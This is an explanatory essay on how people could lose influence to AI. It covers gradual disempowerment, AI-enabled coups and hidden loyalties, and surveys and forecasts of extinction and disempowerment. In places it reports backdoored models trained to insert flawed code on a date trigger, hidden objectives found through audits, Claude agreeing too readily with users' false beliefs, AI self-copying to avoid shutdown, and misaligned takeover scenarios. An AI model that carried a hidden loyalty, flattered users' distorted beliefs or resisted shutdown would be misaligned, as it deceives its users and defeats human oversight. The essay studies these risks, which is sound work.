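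Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and the debate about it. He therefore thinks a "global and permanent" loss of influence is less likely than a mixture of backlash, regulation and conflict. Expecting the technology might even lead people to change course before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, meaning a sudden change in society that is caused by an approaching technological singularity and may delay or prevent it.

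This is a serious gap in the original argument, and Jedlička's examples show that people would probably resist, though not that they would win. As he says, the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against it. Divergence between countries would protect people only if the more cautious countries could hold their own against the others. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. The later the revolt, the less labour or military service people could threaten to withhold, so resistance is most likely to work while employers and armies still need them.

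### What conversations with an AI can tell us

There is little direct evidence about this yet. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for a related problem in individuals. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both papers.

The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them to care less about it. Or, short of time, they might send the council a comment written by the AI that doesn't reflect their views.

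A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have such an effect. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential effect of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

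| What the study found | How often |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a person had come to hold distorted beliefs | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a person had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
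| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

In most of the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what people already believed, for instance that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, rather than inventing anything. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote said afterwards that "it wasn't me". The true rates of harm are probably higher than those in the table, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would amount to about 76,000 of them. The study found the rise over time in a different set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who gave ratings.

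None of this is much evidence about whole societies. The study's definition deliberately leaves out how much power a person has, so even a prisoner can count as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. The subjects of Tegmark's benevolent dictator might do very well by this standard. About 40% of the conversations are about software, and these are among the least likely to be worrying. But companies may stop needing people for software work, so a programmer could use AI for years without a worrying conversation and then lose their job to it.

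Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the two problems. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with people who use AI. If those users pass on the AI's judgments instead of their own, and win because they are faster, important work could gradually stop reflecting what anyone values. This is plausible, but testing it would require following institutions over time to see whether those that use more AI respond less when people object.

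### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how hard new laws are to understand, and AI's share of the economy, measured separately from those of labor and capital. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society. But figures on how much people use AI can mislead. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more of what they want. It suggests interviewing them to find out.

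Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking a more direct measure, the human share of decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to decide something. In an invented example, a committee of nine decides by majority, and some members are AIs or people who always do what an AI recommends. The table shows how many different groups of five independent people could carry a vote.

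| Members who are AIs or always follow one | Groups of five independent people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 126 |
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |

Each step replaces one person, and the last step looks no more dramatic than the first. When AI holds four of the nine seats, the five remaining people can still make a decision if they all agree. Once AI takes a fifth seat, people can't decide anything by themselves. Counting AI members would miss the human members who merely approve the AI's recommendations, so an inspector would have to check how often people disagree with the AI and whether their disagreement changes the result.

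Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to test whether they could return decisions to people, as the city could by writing every tenth budget without its AI. An organization that failed the test would learn which skills to rebuild while some people who had them were still around.

### Keeping people where their refusal counts

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were ready, but they did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. The army replaced him, and other officers carried out the orders. Refusal protects people when a government needs many people to cooperate and can't quickly replace those who refuse.

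Governments could therefore limit how much of their police and army they automate, so that nobody could suppress a large protest without the help of thousands of people, who might refuse. Mowshowitz objects that human oversight is worthless if the overseers don't understand the decisions and will be fired for slowing things down. That is a good objection to having a person approve an AI's investment plans, but it applies less to a soldier, who can see that a crowd is unarmed without understanding how the AI chose the target. The soldier would still need legal protection against being fired for refusing. Armies are under pressure to automate because their rivals do, but police don't fight foreign armies, so the limits might be easier to keep for police.

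Similar reasoning applies to some civilian posts. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reserving certain important decisions for human deliberation, even though it is slower, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. It also proposes protecting the budgets of institutions that deal with long-term problems, so that governments can't spend the money on the latest crisis. Both proposals involve some waste, and a government under strong competitive pressure would be tempted to drop them.

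### AI that helps people act together

People often fail to resist because acting first is risky. Suppose 100,000 employees would strike if they knew the others would join, but anyone who says so alone risks dismissal. AIs acting for the employees could secretly collect promises to strike if enough others do, and reveal them only once there were enough. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with faster opponents, along with better tools for bargaining. They also want better forecasts, for instance from markets in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Davidson thinks many oversight problems would become manageable if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests.

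Such a delegate would be useless if it served the company that sold it, or if the government could tell it what not to discuss, as in Kulveit's imagined conversation. People would need a choice of providers, independent tests of whose interests a delegate serves, and a legal right to use it against the state. Mowshowitz expects measures like these to help a little without solving the central problem. They would do more for employees who can still strike than for people whose absence nobody would notice. Duvenaud therefore wants better forecasting and coordination in place before people lose their practical power. He notes that hardly anyone opposes better institutions, but thinks few people are working on how to design them, with the help of language models, for a world in which institutions no longer need people.

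## A few people control the AI and the rest lose their say

In power concentration, a small group of people controls the strongest AI and, through it, everyone else. The AI does what this group intends. Gradual disempowerment could instead turn even presidents and chief executives into figureheads, but Davidson thinks it much more likely that a few of them would stay in charge while everyone else lost their influence.

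The most detailed account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

### Why rulers have needed other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Inside, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

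Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs help, and each helper might refuse or warn somebody. If each has only a 1% chance of doing so, there is a 90% chance that none of ten helpers will, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance that none of a thousand will. Real plots can survive some refusals, just as the Chinese army replaced General Xu when he refused, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But it shows why a plot becomes much easier if machines can do the work of most of the helpers.

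Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make this possible. In the first, a head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI loyal to that one leader. Unlike human officials, who also care about the law, their colleagues and their families, the AI might only follow orders. The leader could do this openly, because each replacement could look like an ordinary attempt to save money.

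Second, the people who build an AI could give it a hidden loyalty, training it to serve them while it appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares a government that relied on such systems to one run by "foreign double agents". An AI that trains its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary testing might miss a hidden loyalty. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The experiment shows only that one kind of hidden behavior can survive this training, and responding to a date is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

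The third way is for a few people inside a company or government to keep the strongest AI for themselves. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so none has a decisive advantage. Cotra warns that the same gap would matter far more if AI greatly sped up AI research. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Other companies' AI might then be too weak to defend anyone against the leader's.

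### Presidents, companies and quiet oligarchs

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 of those percentage points, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company.

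These numbers come partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model that uses more gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The ranking seems plausible because a head of government already commands an army and a police force. A commenter on Cotra's post likewise thought governments were more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies than to lose to them.

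Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a scenario that Hadshar discussed with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else believes. The oligarchs don't need anyone to arrest lawmakers, so commanders never get an order they could refuse.

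### Tegmark's two versions

Two of Tegmark's scenarios resemble this outcome. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use what it produces. In "1984", a surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence. The winners of an AI-enabled coup might combine the two by using their own superintelligence and forbidding everyone else to build a rival.

They could also watch people more cheaply than any past police state. In 1989 about one East German in sixty worked for the secret police, the Stasi, as an employee or informer. The government had to recruit, pay and trust all of them, and they still failed to save it. An AI could listen to every conversation without informers.

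In the enslaved god scenario, the rulers are safe only while the superintelligence obeys them, a weakness that "1984" avoids. Plotters who replace an army with AI also remove the soldiers who could have resisted it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would already have completed most of the steps it needed to take over.

### Whether it would last

Dictators have usually had more to fear from their own circle than from the public. Insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, according to the political scientist Milan Svolik. Rulers who avoid being overthrown still die eventually. They can pass power to children or allies, but "a lot changes in the handoff", according to Cold Takes.

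AI might remove both limits. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how rulers could make a set of rules outlive them. They would train an AGI to understand the rules and to have the goal of enforcing them, then give it the power to do so. They would store copies of the original AGI in several places, in case somebody destroyed one. As the working AGIs learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goal. The essay compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide what the US Constitution means.

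Medicine or uploading might also keep the rulers from dying of old age. They could design successors who shared their values, or alter their own minds so that their values could never change. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but at technological maturity there would be nothing left to invent.

Madison and Hamilton worked together to get the Constitution ratified, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank, so their ghosts would have given different answers. An AGI that enforces a group's wishes would have to decide what to do when the members disagree, and one member might try to settle the matter by taking control of the AGI.

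One reader of the essay asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight or compete, which would keep the future changing. This objection is good if several groups hold power, but weaker if one group has already defeated the rest. Forethought also suggests that rivals might each control star systems that nobody else could conquer, so the first division of space could last indefinitely.

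The regime could eventually collapse and still outlast everyone living under it. With a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI reduces the yearly chance to 0.01%, it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, longer than the history of writing.

### What stands in the way

Power is still widely spread. Hadshar (2025) points out in *AI might let a few people control everything* that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than about a quarter of world output, and that no company earns even 1%. She also notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Anyone trying to rule the world would have to overcome rival companies, nuclear-armed rival states, and courts. Many people could also defend themselves with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run.

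Open models help less than they seem to, because the amount of work an AI can do depends on the computers available to run it. If a government and its opponents have the same model, but the government has a thousand times as many chips, it can run a thousand times as many AI workers. The opponents could still use the model to uncover lies or find weaknesses in software, but it would not make the two sides equal.

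Rivalry between states may prevent anyone from ruling the whole world, but it doesn't protect people from their own rulers. Three autocrats with AI armies could keep each other in check for centuries while nobody else in their countries had any say.

Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that legal checks and balances developed over centuries for people working at human speed, and might not carry over to vast AI workforces. If a seizure of power took a weekend, a court that needs months to hear a case couldn't do much about it. South Korea's law did work within hours, but that was because lawmakers could reach parliament and soldiers hesitated to remove them.

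The opposing case is therefore fairly strong when a company tries to seize power while its rivals are close behind, but weaker when a head of government gradually gains control of the AI that runs the army, police and civil service.

### The view from below

Suppose a woman applies to start a newspaper and an AI turns her down. Another AI rejects her appeal. If she prints the paper anyway, a police robot takes her press. Twelve people or a superintelligence that answers to nobody may control these machines, and she may have no way to find out which. She can't vote either of them out. Pettit would say that whoever is in control dominates her, even if they later let her publish.

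Extinction is less likely under human rulers than under a misaligned AI that doesn't care about people, because human rulers share human needs. Unless they become uploads or move elsewhere, they need breathable air and tolerable temperatures, so they can't let their industry heat the planet until everyone dies. They probably also want friendship, love and games, as most people do, and can understand why others want them.

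The other difference is that human rulers may hold grudges. A misaligned AI might kill the woman because she is in its way, but it would probably have no wish to see her suffer. A dictator might punish her and her family for an insult, and advanced medicine could make the punishment last for centuries.

Davidson weighs these differences in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note in which he leans toward thinking that human rulers would be worse. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers train AI to be kind and honest, so he expects the average AI to behave better than the average person. But an AI or person who seized power wouldn't be average. The AI's training to accept human control would have failed, though it might still have learned good values. A person who seized power would probably be more self-obsessed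 and ruthless than most. Davidson also worries that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, unless the ruler took its advice.

The argument that AI would be kinder relies on evidence from chatbots, as Davidson acknowledges. Future systems may train mostly on automated tasks that reward results rather than kindness. Human rulers might also become less brutal once nobody could threaten them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The answer depends partly on which outcome one fears more, since human rulers seem less likely to kill everyone but more likely to be deliberately cruel.

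### Limits on what anyone can order

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives. Cotra similarly proposes that the law require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. Anthropic adopted part of this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

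But governments can pressure Anthropic to change that document. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Tegmark responded that people's rights and safety should not depend on a company's internal decisions, and called on lawmakers to put such limits into law.

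An AI that obeys the law would help against a sudden coup, but less against a ruler who can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, surrounded by Nazi stormtroopers, voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore also recommends limits on how much force one person can command. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and no one person would control enough of it to stage a coup. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not impose these limits.

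### Checking for hidden loyalties and sharing access

Outside experts would look for hidden loyalties by examining models, their training data and the code used to train them. Such access made a difference in a 2025 experiment, in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. A real plotter would try harder to hide a loyalty than these researchers did, and might control what the inspectors could see.

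American policy had moved only slightly toward such inspections by late 2026. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Audits would protect the public much better if independent experts carried them out, looked for hidden loyalties and could report to someone other than the company or the president.

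Sharing the strongest systems would make it harder for a few people to gain a decisive advantage. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. Her rule would also let criminals buy a model that was good at breaking into computers. *AI-Enabled Coups* avoids some of this danger by proposing that companies share capabilities with several independent groups, which could include legislatures, courts and outside safety researchers, instead of with every customer. Keeping several companies equally advanced would also help, but could leave each less time to make its AI safe.

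California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This gives officials some warning about systems that nobody outside the company can use. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company could comply without considering whether its executives might use a model to take power.

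According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, only a few dozen people work on reducing this risk. Political support may be easier to find now than later, because nobody yet knows who would control the decisive systems. A president who might lose the next election has reason to limit what the winner could do with an AI army, and a company that might fall behind has reason to want inspectors inside its rivals. A president or company that is clearly ahead will have much less reason to accept such limits or inspections.

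## How likely each outcome is, according to surveys and forecasts

The 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people came mostly from gut feeling. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect the judgments of many more people, but none of the main ones includes a question about how likely people are to survive without influence. Some combine that outcome with extinction. Others count only deaths, so a world in which everyone lives comfortably under an AI's rule would not count as a bad outcome.

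Many people in the field quote a "p(doom)", a casual estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. These numbers, too, may refer to different events despite being similar. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

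### One question about two outcomes

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

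Katja Grace, who has led every round of this survey, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that the question includes disempowerment because AI Impacts wanted to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for extinction. That share may be small, since some respondents described other disasters in their comments.

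Respondents may also interpret "severe" differently. Under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, people are healthy and rich but can never remove their ruler. One respondent might count this as severe disempowerment, while another might leave it out because the people are so well off. The answers therefore don't even set an upper limit on the probability of survival without influence. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon".

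In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question did not mention AI. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

The attendees' comments show that they understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, but added that a disempowered future might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human had disappeared. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives now. Two attendees who expected the same future could therefore have given very different probabilities.

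### How much the wording matters

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts survey's questions push respondents toward alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern.

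The survey's results are better evidence about the effect of wording than either side's opinion. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, which the general version asked about. But the narrower version had a median answer of 10%, compared with 5% for the general version, and a mean of about 19%.

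In another question, people had to assume that the machines Dietterich is skeptical about will exist, and divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is well below the 16% for extinction or severe disempowerment, even though the category is at least as broad and the assumption should have raised the number. People apparently give a disaster less probability when they have to take it from other outcomes.

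These differences are about a factor of two, but wording can change the general public's answers far more. In one experiment, college graduates who answered in percent gave a median of 5% for extinction from AI. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

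Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers, which would be odd if the high answers were a mistake that careful thought corrects. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% is a badly rounded tiny number, but they are weaker if people have no definite number in mind before being asked. People would then take their sense of scale from the question, and neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million would be good evidence of what they believe.

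### Who takes part

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from 15% of them. About half of those who answered gave a chance of at least 5%, so the survey found this view in only about 7% of the people it contacted. We don't know what the other 85% think. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that respondents are more junior than the field as a whole.

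The result would be too high if worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering payment and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Grace also checked the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part to warn others about those effects, so activists are unlikely to have produced the headline figure. However, this also means that much of the support for the figure comes from people who had barely considered the question, which makes the figure a poor forecast. Grace values the figure mainly as evidence against the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

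Selection bias is a much bigger problem for the survey of 59 summit attendees. The organizers invited people who work on existential risk, few of whom would have chosen that career if they thought the risk was tiny. One critic added that the guests mostly came from one intellectual circle and that some had read essays by its prominent members before they answered. The survey is useful as a record of what this circle believes, because the circle influences research funding, but it isn't independent evidence on whether those beliefs are right.

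*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers researchers' worries and gives no probabilities. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into topics, sometimes putting one answer under several.

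| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology, and that speculation about extinction gets too much attention. Their results show that few researchers think first of extinction, but this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to spread lies may well name the lies instead. People also name worries they consider fairly unlikely, as many airline passengers would name a crash.

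The open question let people mention disempowerment without extinction, but hardly anyone did. The categories still overlap, since the example given for existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Who chose to answer is also a problem in this survey. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses in the final analysis are about 4% of the invitations.

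### Forecasts that count deaths

Forecasting studies use more exact definitions, and their participants spend longer on each answer. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

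Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organizers paid participants partly for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk, perhaps because they were better forecasters in general. But superforecasters belong to a small community and often discuss such questions, so they may just have been good at guessing each other's views. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at guessing what experts would say.

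In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it to read and debate for eight weeks. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but neither changed its forecast much. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

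The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a panel that answered in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Forecast | What has to happen by 2100 | Lower median | Higher median |
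|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.1% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) |
| Skeptics and concerned experts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years | 0.12% (skeptics) | 20% (concerned) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% (slow progress) | 10% (rapid progress) |

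Part of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts is about timing. In the main tournament, the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. In a later survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, so the estimates for 2200 differed by a factor of just over two.

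The 2023 study had a similar result. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next 1,000 years, defined as causing extinction, halving the population, or pushing average well-being below 4 out of 10. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. These estimates were close, even though the groups' estimates for an existential catastrophe this century differed by a factor of more than 150.

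The same study's organizers looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an independent evaluator, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animal species that died out after humans arrived.

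None of these forecasts measures the chance that humans survive without influence. If an AI took over tomorrow, killed nobody and made everyone happy, that would not be a catastrophe under any question in the table. Under the 1,000-year question, such a takeover would be a catastrophe only if people were miserable. A forecaster who was certain that an AI would take over and make everyone happy could therefore answer 0% to every question.

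### Questions about who is in charge

One question in the 2023 study comes closest to a forecast of lost influence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked by what year, if ever, AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

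So the typical skeptic, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, still expected AI to be in charge eventually. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm over the next 1,000 years was only 30%, so many of them seem to expect a long period in which AI decides what happens and most people are alive and reasonably content. If so, the two groups disagreed more about when people would lose their influence than about whether they would.

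That may read too much into 22 answers. The institute noted that participants would not necessarily consider the change bad. A reader asked whether the change would include people who follow AI advisers that really represent them, or people who gradually turn into AIs. Neither case would be permanent disempowerment, because people might be able to dismiss the advisers in the first and would have become the powerful party themselves in the second.

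*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The risks, listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, include "loss of human agency and autonomy" and "power centralization". The experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nobody takes new precautions, and an 11% chance with practical, affordable precautions. Even with those precautions, they gave every risk on the list, including loss of agency, at least a 5% chance.

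These numbers are high because the survey's definition of a catastrophe is broad enough to include a million deaths, a worldwide collapse of democracy, or losses of more than $100 billion, which is about $12 per person. An expert who gave 18% to power centralization might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship or of a single monopoly that caused losses of that size. The threshold also made a large difference in the 2026 panel. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, far more than the chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

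That panel also considered authoritarian rule. The Economist Intelligence Unit now classifies only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040. This is a reasonable measure of one way people could lose their say, and the forecast can be checked fairly soon. But the loss of influence it measures may be temporary, since countries have often become democratic again. It also leaves out democracies where people still vote but their votes no longer matter.

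### A probability tree

Since no survey gives the probability of survival without influence, one has to build it from parts. The tree below has three inputs, all invented for illustration:

- a 20% chance of an AI takeover (T);
- a 25% chance of extinction if there is a takeover (e);
- a 30% chance that people are permanently disempowered if there is no takeover (d).

The second number is the same as Greenblatt's estimate. The third has to cover everything from gradual disempowerment to a few people controlling the AI, as well as a benevolent AI that people put in charge themselves. To keep the tree small, suppose that only a takeover causes extinction and that anyone who survives one has lost their influence for good. Then

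extinction = T × e = 20% × 25% = 5%,

survival without influence = T × (1 − e) + (1 − T) × d = 15% + 24% = 39%.

In the remaining 56% of cases, people keep their influence. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Extinction | Survival without influence | People keep influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 39% | 56% |
| Takeover is 10% likely | 2.5% | 34.5% | 63% |
| Takeover is 60% likely | 15% | 57% | 28% |
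| Extinction after a takeover is 5% likely | 1% | 43% | 56% |
| Extinction after a takeover is 95% likely | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| Disempowerment without a takeover is 5% likely | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Disempowerment without a takeover is 70% likely | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The chance of extinction ranges from 1% to 19%, depending on the much-debated probability that a misaligned AI would spare anyone. That probability doesn't affect the chance that people keep their influence. Changing the probability of disempowerment without a takeover leaves extinction at 5% but moves survival without influence from 19% to 71%, further than either of the other inputs does. Surveys cover this input least, and researchers such as Davidson and Kulveit disagree about it.

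Extinction and survival without influence together come to 44% in the first row, whether extinction after a takeover is 5% or 95% likely. Soares and Greenblatt could therefore disagree completely about whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone and still give the same answer to the AI Impacts question, which combines the two outcomes.

If, in line with Soares's view, extinction is 95% likely after a takeover, raising the chance of a takeover from 20% to 60% lowers the chance of survival without influence from 25% to 15%, because most of the additional takeovers leave nobody alive. Preventing takeovers would then make survival without influence more likely, since people who would have died would live to face the slower dangers. The risk of disempowerment could therefore grow while the risk of extinction falls, and a survey about extinction alone would show only the improvement.

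The inputs also differ in how evidence could settle them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Experiments and experience might narrow such disagreements, though eight weeks of debate did little to narrow them among participants in the 2023 study.

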